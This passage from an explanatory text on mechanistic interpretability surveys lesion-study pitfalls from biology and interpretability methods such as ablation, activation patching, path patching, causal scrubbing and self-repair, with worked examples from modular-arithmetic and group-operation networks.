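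Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) later found in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks* that this account did not fit every mouse. They recorded from both hemispheres at once while silencing one of them. On average, silencing reduced correct choices only modestly, from 83.9% to 77.3%. In some mice, each hemisphere kept the plan while the other was silent. In others, silencing the left hemisphere also erased the plan from the right, though silencing the right had little effect on the left. Both hemispheres normally carried the plan in these mice, but it did not recover after the left was silenced because the right had lost it too.

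The difference seems to come partly from training. The mice used their right whiskers for the task, which send signals mainly to the left hemisphere. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the object on the left, the right hemisphere became dominant. Averaging over all the mice would have suggested an organisation that many of them did not have.

### Knockouts that do less than knockdowns

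Geneticists have a similar puzzle. A knockout, which permanently disables a gene, often does less harm than a knockdown, which leaves the gene intact and reduces the amount of protein the cell makes from it. This is surprising because the knockout removes more of the protein.

In 2015 Andrea Rossi, Didier Stainier and others investigated this in zebrafish, using a gene called *egfl7* that is active in developing blood vessels. Knockdown embryos had severe vessel defects, but most knockout embryos had no obvious ones. The simplest explanation was that the knockdown reagent was toxic or interfered with other genes, so the researchers tested this by giving the reagent to knockout fish. Such side effects should have harmed these fish as much as normal fish, but the knockout fish were much less sensitive to the reagent.

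They then found that the knockouts had increased the activity of several related genes and the knockdowns had not. Supplying the product of one of these related genes to knockdown embryos reduced their defects. The original gene did matter for blood vessels, but the knockout fish had compensated for its loss. Later work traced the trigger for this compensation in several mutants to the breakdown of faulty messenger RNA. Mutants that made no messenger RNA from the disabled gene did not compensate, so a knockout's result depended on how researchers had disabled the gene.

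In both the finches and the fish, a permanent loss did less harm than a temporary one, but the two cases support opposite conclusions. Nif contributes no essential information to the adult song, so temporarily silencing it made its role look larger than it is. *Egfl7* does contribute to blood vessels, although the permanent knockout hid this. Researchers could not tell the cases apart by the size of the effect and had to measure how the rest of the system responded. The same applies to self-repair in neural networks.

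### A microprocessor as a test animal

Biologists have no known right answer to check a method against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied common neuroscience methods to a system that engineers understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, and studied a nearly identical version from an Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip, mapped the connections of its 3,510 main transistors and written a simulator that tracks every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

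In the lesion study, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor got far enough to draw the first frame of each game. When disabled, 1,560 transistors each stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. The remaining 45% or so had no effect. No transistor is specialised for a game. Each helps carry out a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, and a game fails if it needs that operation while starting up. A biologist following the usual reasoning would nonetheless label some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors", necessary for that game and no other.

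Their "lesion" forced the transistor's input high, which left the transistor permanently switched on rather than removing it. A transistor stuck on can feed a wrong signal to the rest of the chip, so some games may have failed because of that signal and not because a function was missing. The measure was also coarse, because damage that ruined a game after its first frame would have counted as harmless.

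The other methods did little better:

- An analysis of the wiring sorted transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type.
- Some transistors switched more often at particular levels of screen brightness, as neurons in the visual system might, but the five examples that Jonas and Kording show had no direct part in setting it.
- Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those of brain recordings. These were by-products of the computation.
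- Granger causality, a statistical method that asks whether one signal's past helps predict another, correctly found that the registers (small stores for numbers) influence the accumulator, where results collect. In Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.
- A method that compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns recovered the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Knowing that these signals exist explains very little about how the processor computes.

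A better-known warning about neuroscience's methods is a brain scan in which noise looked like activity in a dead salmon. Most of the patterns in the chip were real, but none of the methods produced the description of its organisation that engineering students learn. In that description, the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers from its registers through an arithmetic unit and back. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors.

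The study is strong evidence that complete data and standard analyses are not enough. It is much weaker evidence against testing hypotheses, because no one proposed a mechanism for part of the chip and tried to refute it. Jonas and Kording write that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them, and that lesions would have meant more if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running. They also think a proposed structure would be fairly easy to test, but they doubt whether anyone could guess the right one for something as complicated as a brain.

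### What carries over to neural networks

A researcher studying a neural network has the access that Jonas and Kording had, and can record every activation or run the same sentence twice with a single number changed the second time. Otchy and colleagues had to compare different birds, allow for drift in their recordings, and discard most of their one-sided lesions because too much of Nif had survived. None of these problems arises in a network. Combined interventions like those on the two hemispheres are also easy to run, although the number of possible combinations grows rapidly.

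Exact control does not remove the problem that Nif illustrates. Later layers are trained on the usual output of earlier ones, so an ablation may give them input unlike any in training. A large drop in performance could then mean that the component was permissive. In the finches, recovery over two days revealed this. A network's weights normally stay fixed during an experiment, so it cannot recover over time, and any compensation has to happen within a single run. The closest equivalent to recovery is to retrain the network without the component, but the network might then learn a new solution.

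Biologists also have better grounds than interpretability researchers for expecting parts to have functions and to recur across individuals. Natural selection has shaped organs and proteins over many generations, so it is reasonable to ask what a heart valve is for. Training also selects for performance, but only that of the whole network, and it need not produce parts with separate jobs. Anatomy also repeats across animals. Every zebra finch has an HVC, so a result from five birds is evidence about a sixth. A head in GPT-2 small, however, may have no counterpart in a retrained copy.

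Biologists within a field have usually also agreed on where an explanation can stop. Machamer and colleagues note that molecular biologists are content to stop at molecules and ions and rarely go down to quantum physics. Interpretability researchers have not settled whether to stop at neurons, heads or directions in activation space. Neuroscientists still disagree about how to divide the brain into functional areas, so the contrast is only partial. But Otchy and colleagues could assume that Nif and HVC were separate structures before they asked what either one did, while interpretability researchers cannot assume this about a direction in activation space.

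## Interventions on networks as tests of a hypothesis

When researchers intervene on a neural network, they overwrite chosen activations and let the remaining layers compute an output. A hypothesis about the network's computation predicts whether and how the output will change. The methods differ in where the replacement values come from and in how much of the hypothesis they use to make the prediction.

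### Ablation

Ablation tests the simplest hypothesis, that a component matters for a task, by removing the component and measuring how much the score falls. In the name task, the score is the difference between the two names' logits.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method in GPT-2 small. They suggested that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, so setting that output to zero can disturb them even if the head carries no information about names.

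Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference texts. This keeps whatever is constant across those texts and removes whatever varies, so the choice of texts determines what the experiment tests. Every ordinary sentence in the name task repeats a name, so an average over such sentences would still carry the signal that a name was repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names.

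Resampling ablation replaces a component's output with its output on a different, randomly chosen text. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues that this comes closest to what researchers usually mean when they call a component unimportant, which is that its output carries no information relevant to the task. They rarely mean that the network makes no use of the output at all. The replacement has all the usual properties of that component's outputs but no connection to the current text.

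If the score drops a lot after an intervention on a component, that is evidence against the claim that the component is irrelevant. No drop is evidence against the claim that the network depends on it, but neither result shows what the component does.

### Ablating everything outside a circuit

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate the rest of the network and compute the faithfulness score introduced earlier:

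faithfulness = (circuit score − corrupted score) / (full model score − corrupted score).

The corrupted score is the network's score when the information it needs is missing everywhere. On the name task, the corrupted text contains three unrelated names, so nothing in the text favors "Mary" over "John" and the corrupted score is about 0. When Wang and colleagues ablated the attention heads outside their circuit, the network's score fell from 3.56 to 3.10. Faithfulness is then 3.10 / 3.56, or 0.87.

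Faithfulness depends on how the researchers corrupt the sentence. Suppose they had made "Mary" the repeated name. The model would then favour "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary", so the corrupted score would be near −3.56. A circuit that still scored 3.10 would have a faithfulness of (3.10 + 3.56) / (3.56 + 3.56), or 0.94.

A low score refutes the claim that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but the circuit can score high without including everything the network uses. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one of them. A researcher who found only one circuit would get a perfect score but miss the other.

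They therefore added a test of completeness. If a circuit is complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full network should lower both scores to about the same level. Their circuit passed when they removed heads at random or one functional group at a time. But when they searched for the heads whose removal would cause the largest disagreement, they found sets that left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two scores, or 87% of the original score. A smaller circuit that left out several groups of heads scored within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the larger circuit did, even though it was easier to show that the smaller one was incomplete.

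Errors can also cancel in the average. If a circuit scored 5.56 on half the sentences and 1.56 on the other half, its average would match the model's 3.56, even though it was wrong by 2 on every sentence. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) recommends measuring the size of the error on each input before averaging.

### Activation patching

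Ablation takes information away, while activation patching inserts specific information. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. The first uses a clean text, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves the activations. The second uses a corrupted text, such as "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted run but gives one component its activation from the clean run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carried information that distinguishes the two texts. The effect is

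(patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score),

which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean result. In the name task, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the sentence by replacing the second "John" with "Mary". They then restored the four heads that Wang and colleagues say suppress the repeated name. The effect was 1.04, a full recovery.

Patching can refute the claim that a component carries none of the information that differs between the two texts. It can also find components that ablation misses. If either of two heads is enough to produce an answer, ablating one changes nothing, as with the two eye-movement areas of the brain. But restoring either head in a corrupted run brings the answer back. However, two texts usually differ in several ways, and one patch cannot show which difference matters.

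### Two hypotheses that predict the same result

The four suppressing heads might send later heads information about *which name* to avoid or *which position* in the sentence to avoid. A researcher can replace the heads' output with the output they produce on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". In that sentence, the repeated name is "Mary" instead of "John", and it first appears in the first position instead of the second. Both hypotheses predict that the replacement will make the model switch to "John". The model does switch, and the score goes from 3.55 to −3.16, so the result supports both hypotheses equally.

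To separate the effect of the repeated name from that of the position of its first occurrence, Wang and colleagues took the heads' output from sentences that changed only one of the two. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is still "John", but its first occurrence has moved. With this change, the score should stay at 3.55 if the heads send only the name and fall to about −3.16 if they send only the position. It was −0.99, between the two predictions.

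The table gives the average score for each combination.

| Repeated name in the source sentence | Same position as in the original | Other name's position |
|---|---|---|
| Same name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The heads send both signals, and position has the larger effect. The formula 2.31*p* + 0.99*n* predicts the six scores with an average error of 7% of the original score. Here *p* is 1 for the original position and −1 for the other position, and *n* is 1 for the same name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. After only the first patch, a researcher could have reported either hypothesis as confirmed.

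### Path patching

When a researcher patches a head, everything that depends on it changes too. Path patching limits the change to chosen routes through the network. To test whether head A affects the answer through head B, Wang and colleagues saved all activations on the original sentence and on one with unrelated names. They reran the original sentence with A's output replaced by its output from the second sentence and every other attention head held at its original output, and recorded the resulting input to B. In a final run on the original sentence, they gave B this altered input, left A unpatched, and recomputed everything after B.

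This method can test whether the four suppressing heads lower the score of "John" directly or steer the attention of later heads. When Wang and colleagues patched only the direct route from each head to the logits, a few heads in the final layers had large effects. Three of these copy the name they attend to into the prediction. When they instead patched the routes into the part of those three heads that determines where they attend, the four suppressing heads in layers 7 and 8 had large effects. The results suggest that the suppressing heads work by steering the attention of later heads.

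Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turned path patching into a test of a complete list of routes. They run the network so that the routes on the list receive the original text and all other routes receive a different one. If the list is complete, the output should not change. Their score is

proportion explained = 1 − (average error with the listed routes) / (average error with no routes listed).

Researchers have used interventions to test a hypothesis about *induction*, in which a model completes "N" with "athan" if "Nathan" appeared earlier in the text. In the simplest account, one head labels each token with the token before it. A second head finds a label that matches the current token and copies the token that carries the label. In a two-layer model, the routes in this account explained only 28.2% of the effect that heads of the second kind had on the model's prediction error.

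The researchers then revised the account where it failed. Letting other first-layer heads pass on information about the current token raised the figure to 48.6%, and letting the model match several recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. On the remaining errors, one head seemed to favour tokens that had appeared before, whatever preceded them. Adding routes for this behaviour raised the figure to 73.5%.

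A list of components can pass an intervention test and still omit some that the network uses. For example, if a network decides by majority vote among identical components, any majority of them will reproduce the result. The score also doesn't show whether the result holds on other kinds of text, or what information travels along a route between components.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing also tests what information parts of a network carry. Researchers write the hypothesis as a graph whose nodes are the steps of a proposed algorithm, and match each step to a part of the network. In Redwood Research's example, a network receives three numbers and should answer "true" if either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C and the third number are irrelevant.

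If this is right, researchers can make two kinds of replacement without harming performance:

- They can replace a part's activation with its activation on any input for which the proposed step gives the same result. When the input is (5, 6, 7), A's activation can come from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. B's cannot, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not.
- They can replace anything the hypothesis calls irrelevant with its value on any input. This includes C's activation and any influence of the second and third numbers on A.

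The procedure starts at the output and works backwards. At each part, it randomly picks one of the permitted replacements, then does the same for the parts that feed into it. One run can therefore combine activations from dozens of inputs. Suppose A actually checks whether the first number is greater than 6. Replacing its activation on 5 with its activation on 8 changes its result, which changes the network's prediction unless B already determines the answer.

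The score is the fraction of performance that survives,

(L_chance − L_scrubbed) / (L_chance − L_model),

where L is the average loss, a measure of prediction error. L_model is the loss of the untouched network, L_scrubbed is its loss after the replacements, and L_chance is the loss when the correct answers are randomly shuffled.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether the parentheses in a sequence are balanced. The basic hypothesis was that two heads check whether the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Under this hypothesis, the model kept 93% of its performance. Adding a claim about how the first two heads get their information lowered this to 88%, adding one about the third head instead lowered it to 84%, and adding both lowered it to 72%. More detailed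 hypotheses permit more replacements and so have more ways to fail, which makes a score hard to interpret without knowing how detailed the hypothesis is. For induction, the simple hypothesis kept 35% of performance and a revised one kept 86%.

A good score does not prove the hypothesis, partly because two properties may always occur together in the data. Hypotheses about either one then permit exactly the same replacements. In the earlier translation example, where every doctor was a man, scrubbing could not show whether a neuron detected doctors or men.

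Mistakes in a hypothesis can also raise the score. GPT-2 small has heads that copy names and others that suppress the copying. On sentences where copying gives the right answer, the second group only hurts performance. If a hypothesis leaves these heads out, the test scrambles their output, which improves performance and can hide the damage from other omissions. Scrambling two correlated outputs independently can have a similar effect if their combined variation was interfering with the answer. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add whichever details to the hypothesis change the score most, which would expose omissions of this kind.

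Few researchers adopted the method. In a later review, one of its creators said this was because it takes effort to implement and makes explanations look bad. He thought they looked bad because they were unimpressive. Another researcher replied that explanations of how toy models do modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

### Interchange interventions

In path patching and causal scrubbing, researchers mostly change things that should not matter if the hypothesis is true, and check that the output stays the same. In an interchange intervention, they change something that should matter and predict the new answer. This is the main test in *causal abstraction*. Under this approach, a simple algorithm is a good description of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

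The test uses two texts, a base and a source. Researchers run the algorithm on the base text, but give one variable the value it has for the source text. They make the matching replacement in the network and compare its answer with the algorithm's. The usual score is the share of text pairs on which the answers agree.

Suppose the variable is the position of the repeated name. The base is the sentence about Mary and John, and the source is "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a drink to", where the repeated name comes first. Given that position, the algorithm discards the first name in the base sentence and answers "John". A rival algorithm that stored the name itself would discard "Alice", who is not in the base sentence, and would favor neither "Mary" nor "John". For such replacements, Wang and colleagues found an average score of −1.96, so the network favored "John", as the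 position algorithm predicts.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe early uses of the method on BERT, a 2018 language model. In 2020, Atticus Geiger and others tested whether a part of BERT represented an entailment relation between words. In a 2021 study of a harder reasoning task, they looked for groups of examples in which every swap gave the predicted answer in both directions. They therefore didn't have to decide how many failures to tolerate, but their conclusion applied only to a narrow set of inputs.

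An interchange intervention can refute a proposed match between an algorithm and a network, but it cannot show that the match is unique. The risk of a spurious match grows when researchers search for one automatically, as in *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns the directions in activation space that best fit a variable. If the search allows arbitrarily complex transformations, it can find a match even in a network with random weights.

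### Activations the network never produces

Interventions other than ablation can also give later layers input unlike any in training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined interventions based on DAS, SAEs and mean differences (shifting activations along the average difference between two groups of inputs). In all three cases, the altered activations differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ from each other, even when the model's answers changed as intended.

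Unnatural activations do not necessarily invalidate a result. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tested whether successful interventions worked only because they triggered activity outside the normal range in later layers. For full patching, mean differences and DAS, this was true of at most 0.8% of successes in any unmodified model and task. It was true of none in Qwen2.5-7B, but that figure rests on fewer cases because interventions rarely changed the model's answer on one of the tasks. As a remedy for DAS, the paper also tried adding a training penalty for pushing later activations out of their normal range.

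Another safeguard is to repeat the intervention at a control location. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studied where Gemma 3 stores the confidence level it will state. Patching one token position at layer 25 restored 24.3% of the original confidence, while patching the next position gave −1.4%, even though it disturbed the activations about equally. General disruption would have affected both positions, so it does not explain the result.

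### The choice of corruption and metric

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a text: swapping a word for a similar one, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower", and adding random noise to the vectors that represent the word. When they restored groups of five neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 on factual questions, which seemed to show where the model recalls facts. The peak largely disappeared with word swaps. Across different group sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with word swaps.

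Patching layers in groups also exaggerated the peak, which was usually at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects from patching the same layers one at a time. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and treating a group's effect as the joint effect of its layers. They do not claim that results obtained by adding noise are false. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping words gave a sharper peak than adding noise did.

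On the name task, noise appears to break the mechanism under study. The heads that copy names normally give 58% of their attention to the correct name, but with noise they give 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the four suppressing heads had an effect of 1.04 with word swaps but only 0.49 with noise.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found a similar problem with prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which GPT-2 small completes with another number 88.1% of the time. The rate fell to 26.9% when they passed a noisy version of the number through all the attention heads, but stayed at 88.1% when they used a different real number. Adding noise therefore identifies heads that merely recognise a number, while swapping in another number identifies those that respond to its value. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever a suitable replacement word exists.

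The choice of metric can also cause researchers to miss components. Wang and colleagues found two heads that work against the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda missed one of them when they measured the probability of "Mary" instead of the difference in logits. That probability was already about 0.03 in the corrupted run, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03, and their detection threshold was a drop of 0.027. The logit difference has no such lower bound, and it ignores heads that raise the scores of all names equally, so Zhang and Nanda prefer it.

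The results also depend on which words are replaced. Replacing the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name-copying heads, while replacing the two names at the start of the sentence revealed all three with almost every technique. Zhang and Nanda suggest trying several corruptions because different ones trace different information.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they removed all three name-copying heads at once, but its score fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the name, and one of the heads that had worked against the answer now supported it. The team suspected that this happened because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so favors networks with backups.

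McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They distinguished a layer's *direct effect* (what it adds to the answer's logit without going through later layers) from its *total effect* (how much the logit changes when the layer is ablated). The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

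"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) ablated each layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts and measured how the later layers responded. Some attention layers contributed more to the answer, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, where the pattern was most regular, compensation explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response.

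Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, ablating it should lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3, an effect called self-repair. Researchers found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head.

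Some of it involved no backup at all. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a useful head usually shortens the vector, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything that remains is amplified. If no later component responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

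Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm typically makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as rough.

Self-repair interferes less with the search for circuits than with estimates of a single head's effect. To find a circuit, researchers only need to decide whether each head belongs in it, and the most important heads usually stand out even after partial repair. Heads near the threshold can still be misclassified. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation (which changes the vector's length most), holding LayerNorm's divisor fixed, or using path patching. McGrath and colleagues also recommend measuring how later layers respond.

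Later work suggests that layers also counteract each other when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer through much of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between their contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means no relation. The pattern was absent early in pretraining and developed later. It did not appear in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup heads in the name task.

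Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's contribution up and down to test whether the second layer was responding to it. The second layer's opposition rose and fell almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution entirely, the second layer sometimes supplied part of it instead of opposing it, which resembles self-repair. The correction was also selective, cancelling some directions almost completely and strengthening others.

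One hypothesis, suggested without a direct test, is that each layer produces several candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit the context. If it is right, a researcher who patches or amplifies a feature at one layer may be changing something the next layer would have removed. That could explain why steering a model sometimes requires amplifying a feature to ten times its highest natural value. Patrawala and colleagues propose intervening only on directions that the next layer preserves, which researchers can estimate from how that layer responds to small changes in its input.

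## Small models where rival explanations could be settled

Self-repair and correlated properties of text often make it unclear why an intervention on a language model had the effect it did. Some researchers therefore study small networks trained on tasks simple enough that they can test every possible input and inspect every weight. A popular task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, so 10 + 5 = 3 modulo 12.

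### A network that adds by rotating

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and they trained it on 30% of them. The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

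Their hypothesis is that the trained network places numbers on a circle and turns addition into rotation. It represents the number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the values for *a* and *b* according to two trigonometric identities:

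cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The final matrices use a third identity to score each candidate answer *c*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer. The network adds up such scores for several frequencies.

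The sum 3 + 4 = 2 modulo 5 is small enough to work by hand. With *k* = 1, each number is 72° further round the circle than the one before, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. The first identity gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, which is the cosine of 144°, the position of 2. The table shows each candidate's score at two frequencies.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
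| Score with *k* = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score with *k* = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency already gives 2 the highest score, but adding the second widens the gap between 2 and the next-highest answer. A wider gap matters more modulo 113, where any single frequency would give some wrong answer a score of 0.998. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

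The hypothesis makes predictions about every stage of the computation. The vectors for the input numbers should contain only a few frequencies, and they had substantial components at just six, including the five that later parts of the network used. The matrix that turns MLP activations into logits should consist of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of these five frequencies, and those directions reproduced it with an error under 0.55% of its size. The MLP's activity along each direction should follow the sine or cosine of *w*(*a* + *b*), which explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. The fit was looser for single neurons, with 433 of the 512 closely matching a simple formula in sines and cosines of one frequency.

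Nanda and colleagues then ran ablations that could have refuted the account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. The loss was already tiny, so this matters mainly as evidence that the discarded parts were not needed. When they removed the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

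The account also helped explain grokking. The researchers followed the mechanism as it formed by measuring the loss with only the five frequencies, and again with everything except those five. The mechanism developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. Accuracy then jumped as weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) removed the memorised answers. The researchers could not predict when the jump would happen.

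### Clock and pizza

Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results in transformers with other depths and other prime numbers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reported a Fourier algorithm in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time. But *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small change to the architecture can produce a different algorithm.

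Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other gave every position the same fixed attention weight. Both reached perfect accuracy, and both placed the numbers on circles. The ordinary transformer added by rotating around the circle, as in the earlier account. Zhong and colleagues call this the *clock* algorithm, and they call the other transformer's method the *pizza* algorithm.

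The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the points for *a* and *b*. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the answer by working out which pizza slice the midpoint is in. The clock algorithm has to multiply values for *a* by values for *b*, which attention makes possible. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its score for candidate *c* is

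|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks as the two points approach opposite sides of the circle. The second is the clock score. Modulo 5, for example, the sums 1 + 1, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 all equal 2. With *k* = 1, the clock algorithm gives the correct answer a score of 1 for all three sums, while the pizza algorithm gives it 1, 0.81 and 0.31 respectively.

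Zhong and colleagues used this difference to test the two accounts against each other. They defined *distance irrelevance*, which is close to 0 if the correct answer's logit depends mainly on *a* − *b* and close to 1 if it does not. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one. They also compared how a logit responds to small changes in the vectors for *a* and *b*. The two responses should match under the pizza algorithm, which uses only the average of the vectors, and usually differ under the clock algorithm, which multiplies them. Their average similarity was 99.37% in the network with fixed attention and 33.36% in the ordinary one.

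Keeping only one of the circles in the fixed-attention network reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and the network failed completely at particular values of *a* − *b*, as the pizza account predicts. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%, because sums that are hard on one circle can be easy on another. For each of the three circles separately, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. A researcher who had tried only the clock formula might have taken 75% as decent support for it.

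Nanda's account of the original network still held, since ordinary attention did produce the clock algorithm, but the claim that small transformers in general add this way had to be narrowed. Ablating frequencies would probably not have distinguished the two algorithms, because both depend on a few circles.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions. The networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks needed a larger share. But by a strict criterion, only 34.31% of the one-layer networks had circular representations, and only between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those algorithms for later work.

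### Three accounts of the same task

Modular addition is the simplest example of combining the elements of a *group*. A group is a set of reversible operations in which doing any two in a row is equivalent to doing a single operation from the set. Another group, S₅, contains the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Researchers trained networks with one hidden layer to take two rearrangements and output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing both.

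*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the rotation account to such groups. Each rearrangement corresponds to a matrix, and combining two rearrangements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. On this account, the network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs and finds the candidate answer whose matrix matches the product. The account did not explain how ReLU neurons carry out the multiplication.

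In 2024 Stander and others studied the same models and proposed a different algorithm, based on subsets called cosets. One coset contains the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to the third place. On their account, the two inputs to a neuron cancel out if the correct answer belongs to that neuron's coset. Otherwise, the neuron raises the scores of answers outside the coset.

Stander and others tested the coset account with causal interventions, and the results fitted it. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, ran the same interventions on a network where they knew the account could not hold, and got results in the same direction. Passing these tests was therefore weak evidence for the account, although the interventions could have produced evidence against it.

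Wu and colleagues found that both teams had identified real properties of individual neurons but had not explained how the neurons work together. The missing structure was a small set of vectors that the matrices permute. For S₅, one such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A complete circuit has one neuron for each ordered pair of these vectors, or 25 in all.

The network's score for a candidate answer is a sum with one term per pair of vectors. Undoing the two inputs from the candidate leaves a rearrangement, which is applied to one vector of each pair. The pair's term is minus the dot product of the result with the other vector, multiplied by the pair's strength. The strength is never negative, and it is zero if the pair repeats a vector. If the vectors have length 1, the dot product of two different ones is −1/4. For the correct answer, the rearrangement leaves every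 vector in place, so the two vectors in each pair with nonzero strength remain different and the pair contributes +1/4 of its strength. For a wrong answer, the rearrangement moves some vectors onto their partners, and those pairs contribute −1 times their strength. The correct answer therefore gets the highest score.

The new account also explains a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks learned one matrix representation of S₅ far more often than another of the same dimension. A complete circuit for the more common one needs at least 25 neurons, while a circuit for the other needs 100.

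### Measuring understanding with a proof

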